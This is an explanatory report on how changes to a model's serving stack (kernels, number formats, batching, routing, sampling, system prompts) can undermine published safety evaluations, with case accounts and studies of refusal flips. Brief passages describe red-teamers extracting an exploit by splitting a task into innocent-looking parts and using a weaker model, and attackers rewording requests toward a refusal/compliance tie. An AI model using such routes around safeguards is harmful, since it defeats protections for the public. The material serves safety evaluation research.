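# Which infrastructure changes should invalidate a frontier model's safety evaluation

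## What a safety evaluation covers and what runs beneath the model

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Before a company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), it tests the model for dangerous behaviour and usually publishes the results in a system card. These tests, called safety evaluations, measure a model's refusals, harmful tendencies, dangerous capabilities or safeguards (the components meant to prevent harm), and the company relies on them to justify deployment.

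A model's weights need a serving stack to produce answers for users. This stack consists of chips, compilers, number formats, batching, routing, sampling settings, system prompts and filters. Developers keep revising it after release, often without changing the weights. Some revisions call for new safety tests, while others leave the published results as valid as they were. Aircraft makers, medical-device firms and banks face a similar problem when they change a product or model that has already passed its checks.

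### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user of a chat service uploads a compiled program and asks the model to find security flaws in it. The request first reaches a router, which picks the machines that will handle it. The choice can matter because a large developer may run the same model on several kinds of chip. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during the worst hour.

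The service then assembles the text the model will read. It puts a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before the user's words, and may add earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents and tool descriptions. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, the short pieces that the model handles as units.

An input filter decides whether the request may go further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model on general release since September 2026, describes a two-stage filter for cyberattacks. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes. A separate model then examines whatever the probe flags and decides whether to block the conversation. The upload in this example would probably stop here, since Anthropic blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs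 but allows them in source code. On most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would then answer in place of Fable 5.1. Because the probe reads activations, the filter partly depends on the model's own computation, and a change to the arithmetic beneath the model can alter what the probe receives.

Had the user pasted source code, the request would go on to a scheduler, which groups it with other people's requests because a chip works more efficiently on a batch. The model then handles it in two phases, as Pan and Li (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems*, explain. In the prefill phase it processes the whole prompt at once. In the decode phase it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it:

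x<sub>i+1</sub> = LLM(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i</sub>)

A single different token therefore changes the input to every later step. Many services also use continuous batching, in which the scheduler can remove finished requests and admit waiting ones after any decoding step, as *Geometry-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Serving* (2026) describes. The batch containing the user's request grows and shrinks from token to token for reasons unrelated to the user.

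Each step consists largely of matrix multiplications. A kernel is a small program that carries out one such operation on an AI chip, and a compiler translates the engineers' code into the chip's own instructions. Two kernels for the same multiplication may add the numbers in a different order and return slightly different results. The number format also affects the results. Quantization means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits, for example eight or four where training used sixteen, which saves memory and time but loses some precision. Customers often cannot find out which format they are getting. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven companies that host models and found that only Together AI publishes the format for each model.

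The system uses the final numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one. Greedy sampling takes the most probable token, while top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable. Sampling also depends on other layers of the system. One fault that InfoQ reports, which a list of sampling settings would not have revealed, was a latent compiler bug that broke a top-k operation on Google's chips and affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

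An output filter may check the answer and withhold it. Slower monitoring can look through past conversations for misuse after the user has gone.

### What each kind of evaluation depends on

Tests of refusals and harmful tendencies give the model prompts or simulated tasks and grade its behavior. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages. With identical weights, 94.67% of responses were harmless through the programming interface without a system prompt, and 99.53% were harmless on the company's consumer site with a near-final version of the production system prompt. Refusals of benign requests were also higher on the consumer site, at 0.34% compared with zero. Anthropic left its production filters out of both runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also leaves them out of its jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to talk the model out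 of refusing, and OpenAI states that these tests measure only one layer of robustness. Results of this kind depend on the system prompt, the sampling and the arithmetic used to run the model, but a new output filter does not change them.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure how much a model could help an attacker, so testers remove anything that might limit its performance. Anthropic ran its cyberattack tests with safeguards off on Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser restrictions. For some biology tests, it used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse, and judged it representative. Applying these results to the public product therefore depends on an argument that the tested versions are similar enough to it, even before anyone changes the serving stack.

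A capability score depends on the time, tools and instructions a model is given, but hardly on filters. The ExploitBench benchmark counts how many of 16 steps towards a working attack a model completes, on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 steps in a single uninterrupted attempt, and 12.61 when the test software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early without a full exploit. A developer that later allows longer reasoning or connects a new tool may be serving a more capable system than the one it tested.

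The third kind of evaluation measures the strength of safeguards, so it has to test the protected system as users will encounter it. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests attacking Fable 5.1 and obtained no complete working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions its testers did get one by splitting the task into innocent-looking parts and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Almost any layer can affect a result like this, including some that seem to be only routine infrastructure. Anthropic publishes no cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1. It says its classifiers fired consistently across the capability tests and routed the work to Opus 4.8, so the product performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does. If the company substituted a stronger fallback model, that reasoning would no longer hold, even though Fable's weights had not changed.

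### What it means to invalidate a result

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats an evaluation as an inference from performance on a test to behaviour under conditions the test left out. It sets three requirements for this inference. The sample must be large enough to separate a real difference from noise, the test inputs must resemble those in deployment, and the model's robustness must extend beyond the examples tested. A result that meets all three can still fail to carry over if the system that receives the prompts has changed.

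A safety evaluation may find that the tested configuration, here called the baseline, has some property, such as refusing 99% of a class of harmful requests. Anyone who applies that finding to a changed system assumes that the new system resembles the baseline in every respect that matters to the property. A change invalidates the result when it removes the grounds for that assumption, even though the result may still be true of the new system. For example, a developer might install a faster attention kernel, and the new system might refuse exactly the same prompts as the old one. But until someone tests the new system, or gives a good reason why the kernel could not affect refusals, the developer has no grounds for applying the 99% figure to it.

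Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split a safety claim into two assertions: that a configuration had the property when it was tested, and that people who use the same model name today reach that configuration. They call a claim "unbound" if a later party has no reliable way to recover the tested configuration from the name, even if the claim is true. Their main concern is the outsider who cannot see what a company is serving, and none of the 13 providers in *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* solves this problem in its public documents. Invalidation is a wider problem, because even a developer with perfect records may not know whether replacing a kernel affects refusals. Their definition also counts a name as unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations, and the hard part is deciding which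 differences are material.

A change therefore usually invalidates particular results rather than a whole system card. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) recommends asking which claim a measurement supports, and under what conditions and assumptions. By that approach, retraining an output filter undermines the results of the 74 hours of attacks on Fable 5.1 but not the ExploitBench score, which Anthropic measured with filters off.

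All of this requires a configuration record, a versioned list of every component and setting of the tested system. Configuration mistakes happen even at this stage. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 19 days after publishing them, because the earlier runs had used the wrong configuration.

### Three responses to a change, and what certification adds

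A developer that changes its serving stack can respond in three ways. In a full re-evaluation, it repeats every test it relied on when deciding to deploy, and the new configuration becomes the baseline. In a partial re-evaluation, it repeats only the tests whose results depend on the altered layer and explains why the other results still apply. With a logged change, it enters the change, date and reason in the configuration record and repeats no safety tests.

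Abraham and Bucknall propose a graded scheme. A large enough shift in capability or refusals would trigger a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in general behaviour would trigger an update to the documentation, and a change to a component such as a system prompt or routing policy would at least require a logged disclosure. But a developer can't know that refusals have shifted without first running some test on the new system, so it would need a quick screening test or a way to judge from the change itself how much testing is needed.

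Regulated industries handle this judgement through certification and recertification. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets specified requirements, based on evidence such as tests, design documents and inspections. It applies to the product as described in that evidence and does not guarantee that the product will never fail. Recertification is a fresh decision, which may become necessary because the product has changed or the certificate has expired. For a hosted AI model, as Ristea and Mavroudis describe the logic, an auditor would certify the model at one date and later check whether the deployed system is still the certified one. If it is not, the system needs recertification. Taken literally, that would require recertification for every new compiler version, so a workable regime also needs a rule for changes too small to count. People use a system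 card much as they would a certificate, but the developer writes it about its own product.

### Why neither simple rule works

Serving systems vary too much to repeat the full safety evaluation after every change. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names and recorded the backend configuration code that OpenAI returned with each response. They counted between 37 and 223 different codes per name, and the count of 37 was for a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, and many configurations were probably running side by side. The counts are evidence of a varied and shifting backend, but they don't show whether the model's behaviour changed.

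Full evaluations are slow. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic convened panels of biology and chemistry experts and ran a 16-hour exercise that paired five biologists with specialists in using language models. One cyber benchmark has 869 tasks with a limit of six hours each, so it would take more than 5,000 hours to run if every attempt used its full time. Anthropic says it may skip the most laborious studies even for some new models, where it does not expect them to change its risk assessment. A company that skips these studies for new models will not convene an expert panel for a kernel change.

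The figures for Fable 5.1 with and without a system prompt contradict the opposite rule, that the same weights make the same model. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that when a deployment choice changes how the model runs, the developer should rerun the safety tests under the new conditions. This is sensible, but it leaves open what counts as a change of conditions. Under continuous batching, the batch size changes after each token, so even an unchanged system runs under a range of conditions, and a baseline has to describe that range.

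Choosing which tests to repeat is also difficult. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that Anthropic added in April 2026 to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers shorter. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, Anthropic's engineers ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction four days after shipping it. The loss was in code quality, and nobody reported a safety failure, but a narrow set of safety tests could miss a change in refusals in the same way. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations for every change to that system prompt. It can retest this one layer of one product every time because software can run the tests, whereas software can't run an expert panel.

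## How the same weights come to give different answers

To choose which tests to repeat, a developer has to know how a change in the serving stack can alter the text users read. Some changes affect only the last digits of the model's arithmetic. Others, such as a new temperature setting or a routing mistake, can change the answer without changing the arithmetic.

### Rounding and the order of addition

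Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Many services run language models in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent only numbers 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart, so the chip rounds any other value in that range to the nearest one.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1.0 makes 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1.0, so the chip rounds it up:

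(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 → 1.0078

If the chip starts with 0.0016 + 1.0, it rounds the result down to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, and it rounds down again:

(0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 → 1.0

Both orders are valid, and in the 32-bit format FP32 they give the same result. But order can change FP32 sums too, and longer sums can vary more. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

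A language model performs a vast number of such additions for each token. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and converts the logits into probabilities. A discrepancy in the last digits usually doesn't change the output, because one token is well ahead. Yuan and colleagues show a case where it did. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. When they ran the same question on a different configuration, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy sampling therefore produced "know" the first time and "have" the second.

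Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two tokens have to be for batching to change which one ranks first. They compared 32,640 next-token predictions from a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, processing each text first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed 62 times (0.19%). Every change occurred where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, which means the second token was at least 95% as probable as the first. Only 4.3% of predictions were that close. When they processed each text alone twice, nothing changed.

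### How other users' requests affect the result

Thinking Machines Lab traces this variation in language models to batch size. It rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from the chip's many cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Its engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got identical bits every time.

To multiply matrices, a kernel adds up long lists of products. With a large batch, each core has enough work computing whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and add the subtotals at the end, which changes the order of addition. Since the batch size depends on how busy the server is, a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

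The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy sampling, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on which or how many other requests the server processes with it. Such a kernel always adds a request's numbers in the same order. For attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, the lab achieved this by splitting the conversation into parts of a fixed size and letting the number of parts vary. A conversation of 1,000 tokens always becomes three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

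But the kernels were slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, a widely used serving program. They took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after the lab improved the attention kernel. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415.

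Researchers have since found faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens quickly, then recheck them in batches of a fixed shape and discard any that don't match. *MarginGate* (2026) rechecks only the steps where the top two tokens are close, which came to 18.56% of steps on Llama-3.1-8B. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant and increases response time by 5.4% to 6.9%. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation enters when the serving program chooses a kernel based on the batch. Fixing that choice in advance raised the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. At least for the open models in these experiments, speed is no longer a good reason to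 run a safety evaluation on kernels whose results vary with load.

With batch invariance, Xin and colleagues guarantee identical outputs only within one deployment, with the same model and fixed settings, so moving to other chips can still change the text. But batch invariance makes the effect of such a move easier to study. If load no longer affects the output, any difference between the old and new systems on the same prompt, with greedy sampling, comes from the move.

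A short trial, such as one that tests only a single text length, can also suggest that a system is batch-invariant when it isn't. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no disturbance with texts of 512 tokens in batches of 8, 16 or 32. But with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 disturbed more than half of the predictions, while batches of 32 disturbed none.

### Quantization

Quantization usually involves much coarser rounding than a change in the order of addition. In a simple scheme, the software divides the numbers into blocks, chooses a scale *s* for each block, and replaces every number *x* with a small integer *q*:

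q = round(x / s), and later x ≈ s × q

Four bits can represent 16 integers, for example from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes the integer 2, and the model computes with 0.2. Eight bits can represent 256 integers, so the scale can be about one-sixteenth as large for the same range of values, and the rounding error shrinks in proportion.

Developers can round the weights, the activations or the attention cache. They usually round the weights once, before serving begins. The original weight file may be unchanged, but the server computes every user's answers with a rounded copy. Averaging over more test runs cannot remove this error because, unlike effects that depend on server load, it is the same in every run.

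Activations depend on the prompt, so the server has to round them as it works. Some systems choose the rounding scale from the largest value in the whole batch, so one unusually large value in one user's request can make the rounding coarser for everyone else in the batch. Xin and colleagues warn that results can't be batch-invariant when FP8, an 8-bit format, is used with scales of this kind.

The attention cache, often called the KV cache, stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a conversation so that the model does not have to recompute them. The cache grows with every token, so developers have reason to shrink it to save memory. But the model reads it at each later step, so an error in one entry can affect the rest of the answer.

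Precision matters even between formats of the same size. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 gives up three bits of precision for a wider range, so its steps are eight times as large. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the disturbances that batching caused and found that they were also exactly eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16. On one GPU, batching changed the top token in 45 of 32,640 predictions in FP16, 320 in BF16, and none in FP32.

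### Compilers, chips and serving programs

A compiler or serving program can fuse two operations into a single kernel. Suppose one operation adds two lists of numbers and the next rescales the sum. If they run separately, the first kernel rounds the sum to 16 bits and writes it to memory, and the second reads it back. A fused kernel can keep the sum on the chip at higher precision, which avoids the round trip to memory and often the rounding. Both versions compute the same formula, but the last digits of their results may differ.

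Fusion can save a lot of time. Gond and colleagues found that performing one common rescaling operation in separate steps was up to seven times slower than using a fused kernel, partly because of the extra steps. A new compiler version may fuse different operations, and a new chip may need different kernels. Spreading a model over more chips also changes how sums are added up, since each chip computes a subtotal and the system then combines them.

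An engineer often can't tell from the code whether such a change will affect the output. Xin and colleagues tested 18 settings of a kernel used in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and all produced output that matched the standard setting's bit for bit. In an attention kernel, two settings that differed only in how they divided the work gave different values for 31 of 32 token probabilities. Nothing in the source code distinguishes the two cases, and whether a setting changes the output varies between deployments. Trying every configuration is impractical because that attention kernel has 18,472 of them, and measuring each one once would occupy a four-GPU machine for about 4.8 days. To show that a kernel update is harmless, a developer will usually have to measure the configuration it plans to run.

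Yuan and colleagues tested how far these differences could move a benchmark score. They ran four models with greedy sampling on 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's scores varied by only 1.04 points. Short tests exaggerate the effect, and so would a safety test with a few dozen prompts.

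### Sampling and routing

Sampling settings act after the model has computed its logits. The most familiar is temperature, *T*, which enters the formula that turns logits *z* into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model has a 90% chance of starting its reply to a harmful request with a refusal and a 10% chance of starting to comply. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of compliance falls to about 1.2%. At zero, which means greedy sampling, the model always refuses. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, only the refusal would remain, even at a temperature of 1. An evaluation with greedy sampling would record only refusals on this prompt, while a service running at temperature 1 without such a threshold could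 give the start of a harmful answer to one in ten users who send it.

The setting a developer requests may differ from the one the model receives. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, reports in *Honor temperature 0 on Claude for deterministic output* that its library used to treat a temperature of zero as a blank setting, so Claude ran at its default of about 1.0. A tester who requested zero through the library would have written the wrong temperature in the configuration record.

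Routing can change the chip, kernels and number format all at once. Two people who send the same prompt at the same moment may therefore reach different configurations, and some services may send one of them to a different model.

### From one token to a whole answer

Small chances of divergence add up over a long answer. If each token has a probability *p* of differing between two systems, and the chances are independent, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens differs somewhere is

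1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each token has a 0.1% chance of diverging, about 63% of 1,000-token answers will diverge. Nearly all 10,000-token answers will, and reasoning models often reach that length. These estimates are rough because near-ties cluster in some passages and are rare in others.

Once one token differs, the rest of the text rarely returns to the original. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then under load, and compared the answers. Most pairs matched for hundreds of tokens, and some for all 512. But after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

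Most of these divergences are harmless because near-ties tend to occur between wordings that serve equally well, as with Feynman's birthplace. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solution changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33. Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16. Nearly all of these changes were invisible in the overall score, which moved by no more than about 0.3 percentage points for either model because most of the changed answers either cancelled each other out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

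Refusals are more exposed to rounding differences because a reply often depends on its first few words. A model usually refuses after opening with "I can't" and complies after opening with "Here is". If these openings are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide between them and change the test result from pass to fail. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* links some changed test results to this mechanism. Of 55 suspected cases, which included both safety and capability prompts, 22 were reproduced with standard kernels and none with batch-invariant kernels.

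Rounding alone should rarely overturn a firm refusal. If a refusal is nine times as probable as compliance, the two logits are about 2.2 apart. In the BF16 tests by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 99.9% of the disturbances were no larger than 0.375. Their model was tiny by current standards, so the figure may not carry over to a frontier model. Coarse quantization, a new system prompt or a compiler fault could move the logits much further than a change in batch size does. An attacker who keeps rewording a request until the model's answers start to vary is also likely to end up near a tie between refusal and compliance, where even small disturbances can change the answer.

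### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to overlapping faults in routing, server configuration and compilation. The company had not changed the models' weights to save money or cope with demand, and it denies ever lowering quality for those reasons.

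The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens, and its router sent some ordinary, shorter requests to them by mistake. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages would probably go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished installing the fix on all platforms two weeks later.

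The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its servers with Google's TPU chips. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some programmers received code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

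The third fault came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computed its next-token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor natively uses FP32, and Google's compiler, XLA, converted some operations to FP32 by default to save time. As a result, two operations that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes ran at different precisions and gave different results, which could remove the best token from the list of candidates. Anthropic noticed the symptom in December 2024, when the model occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, and installed a workaround.

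In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the sampling code to correct the precision mismatch. They believed this removed the cause, so they also took out the workaround, which exposed a different bug. The system used an approximate top-k operation to find the most probable tokens quickly. This operation was supposed to make errors only among unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results.

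The bug was very hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it had affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, reported on 9 September that the company had resolved two bugs, and added on 12 September that the second had also affected Opus 3. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate operation with an exact one that was slightly slower. This change can alter which tokens fall just inside a top-p threshold, so the repaired sampler was not quite the same as the original.

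Anthropic's testing process included benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. According to Anthropic, engineers also made spot checks and released changes to small groups of servers or users first. None of these measures caught the faults in time. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final answer may miss the mistake. The evaluations were also too noisy to distinguish a small decline from random variation. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server would have missed the routing fault, and the compiler fault appeared only under particular conditions.

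User reports were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could inspect. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

The company responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on its production systems. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, thought the company was relying too heavily on evaluations and pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small component at a time. His criticism has some merit for the top-k fault, because comparing the fast operation with an exact one over a range of batch sizes would have been a more direct test than grading finished answers. But the routing fault involved no broken component of that kind, and finding it required tests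 that passed through the live router.

Anthropic describes the faults as losses of quality and reports no change in refusals or safeguards. Its safety evaluations detected no problem, which could mean that the models' refusals were unaffected or that these evaluations were no more sensitive than the quality benchmarks.

### Claude Code in 2026

Users made similar complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In an account published on 23 April, Anthropic identified three product changes. This time the programming interface and the systems that run the model were unaffected.

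On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence on most tasks but much faster answers. The company underestimated how much users would mind the drop in intelligence, and it restored the higher setting on 7 April.

A second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to it later. Anthropic meant the change to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews by people and machines, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated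 change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

The third change was the system-prompt instruction to write shorter answers, in force from 16 to 20 April. It told the model to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail, and to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. The damage came from the instruction in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing it alone might have understated the loss.

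As in 2025, the complaints were about quality, and Anthropic reported no safety failure. The changes reached different groups of users on different dates, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Many employees had been using a version for testing new features instead of the public one. Anthropic now plans to have more of them use the exact public version. It also plans a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

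## What happens to refusals and dangerous capabilities when the stack changes

Several researchers have directly tested how changes to the serving stack affect refusals, which Anthropic's faults do little to show. Using open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, they keep the weights and prompts fixed, change something in the serving stack, and grade the answers from before and after the change.

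Two of the reported measures are easy to confuse. The flip rate is the share of test prompts whose pass or fail label changes between two configurations, in either direction. The net change is the difference in overall pass rate, in which opposite flips cancel. If, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the new configuration answers 50 harmful prompts that the old one refused and refuses 50 that the old one answered, the flip rate is 10% and the net change is zero.

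### DriftBench and a blocked migration

*DriftBench* (Vitale, 2026), the broadest of these experiments, collected 236,985 responses from five open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Its 105 configurations combined four types of GPU, three serving programs and 16-, 8- and 4-bit number formats. It used greedy sampling throughout, so random sampling could not cause a flip.

The flip rate was 16.74% for mathematics, 7.97% for safety prompts, 1.55% for tasks with long texts and 0.09% for code. A team that checked a new configuration only on code would have seen almost no flips.

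In one case Vitale planned to move Llama 3.1 8B from Nvidia's H100 chips, using a 16-bit format, to the newer B200 chips, using an 8-bit one. The usual measurements showed no problem. Output per second rose by 31%, while response times and perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, stayed stable. But the answers to 124 of 520 safety prompts (23.85%) changed between safe and unsafe. Because 65 became unsafe and 59 became safe, the share of unsafe answers rose by only 1.15 percentage points. Vitale's test blocked the migration.

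Whether that was the right decision depends on what the developer had claimed. If it had published only an overall refusal rate, the old figure would still have been nearly correct. But a developer may also have relied on the model refusing particular prompts, such as those outside testers had used to find a weakness. The overall rate doesn't show that 65 prompts the old system handled safely now get unsafe answers.

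Some of these flips are hard to detect automatically. In one of Vitale's examples, both systems began with almost the same sentence declining to help, but the new one then complied. A scorer that looks for refusal phrases would have marked both answers as refusals.

Greedy sampling exaggerates the effect. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift in their probabilities can reverse the answer every time, while under random sampling it only changes the odds slightly. Vitale still found flip rates of 2.7% for safety prompts and 5.6% for mathematics at a temperature of 0.7, so the effect persists under the settings most users encounter.

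Vitale also tried to predict flip rates without running every test. He fitted a statistical model to some of the configurations and tested it on a chip, number format, serving program or language model he had left out. He scored the predictions with R², which is 1 when they are perfect and 0 when they are no better than guessing the average. R² was 0.909 for the B200 chip and 0.763 for the 4-bit format, but only 0.479 for the SGLang serving program and 0.118 for the Qwen model. Vitale concludes that developers can often predict the effect of new hardware or precision from earlier measurements, but have to measure the effect of each new serving program or model.

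The type of workload and the serving program accounted for most of the statistical model's predictive power, and the hardware for less than 0.3%. The high prediction score for the B200 therefore means that flip rates on the new chip resembled those on the older ones. It does not mean that the change is small. The score also covers only rates, so a developer who wants to know which prompts have become unsafe still has to run them.

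### Changing only the batch

Sahil Kadadekar found far smaller effects from batching. In the first experiment of *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, an automatic scorer graded 31,410 answers from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%, which suggested that refusals were unusually fragile.

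Kadadekar then read 63 of the suspected safety flips and judged 17 genuine. In the others, the scorer had made a mistake, often because the model had refused in different words. The corrected rate of about 0.16% is rough because one person made all the judgements, but most of the original signal evidently came from scorer errors.

The apparent fragility of refusals also disappeared in a larger experiment with 15 models, where safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The rate of change for safety prompts ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The method used to train refusals did not predict this rate, but the amount of text that changed under batching did, with a correlation of 0.909. A developer can therefore count changed texts without grading them, then test refusals more thoroughly on models whose text is unstable. The changes in safety labels did not lean towards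 harm, since models went from complying to refusing in 159 cases and from refusing to complying in 81.

A further experiment varied which other requests shared the batch. It found no overall effect, although 28 of the 31 flips with a clear direction went from safe to unsafe. The experiment could detect only shifts of at least 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had been processed together in only 22.1% of cases. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect from other users' requests, but not a small one.

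The clearest evidence of the cause is still a test of 55 suspected cases, 22 of which flipped, all on safety prompts. With batch-invariant kernels, none flipped and no text changed.

### Why the two sets of results differ so much

Compared with Kadadekar's corrected flip rate, the rate in Vitale's migration is about 150 times as high, and DriftBench's average for safety prompts is about 50 times as high. Part of the gap comes from the kind of change. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) compared batching and quantization on the same model with the same grading, using 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Sending the same requests in a different order, which changes the batches, flipped 1.72% of the grades. Storing the weights in 8 bits flipped 3.38%, and storing the attention cache in 8 bits flipped 3.36%. Batch-invariant kernels eliminated the flips from reordering,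 but the 8-bit formats still flipped between 3% and 4% of the grades.

The difference was larger for short answers. On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, reordering flipped at most 0.41% of grades and the 8-bit formats flipped about 2.6%, at least six times as many. Grades on long mathematical solutions flipped often under either kind of change. Rane did not test refusals, but a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses, so the short answers may be the better comparison.

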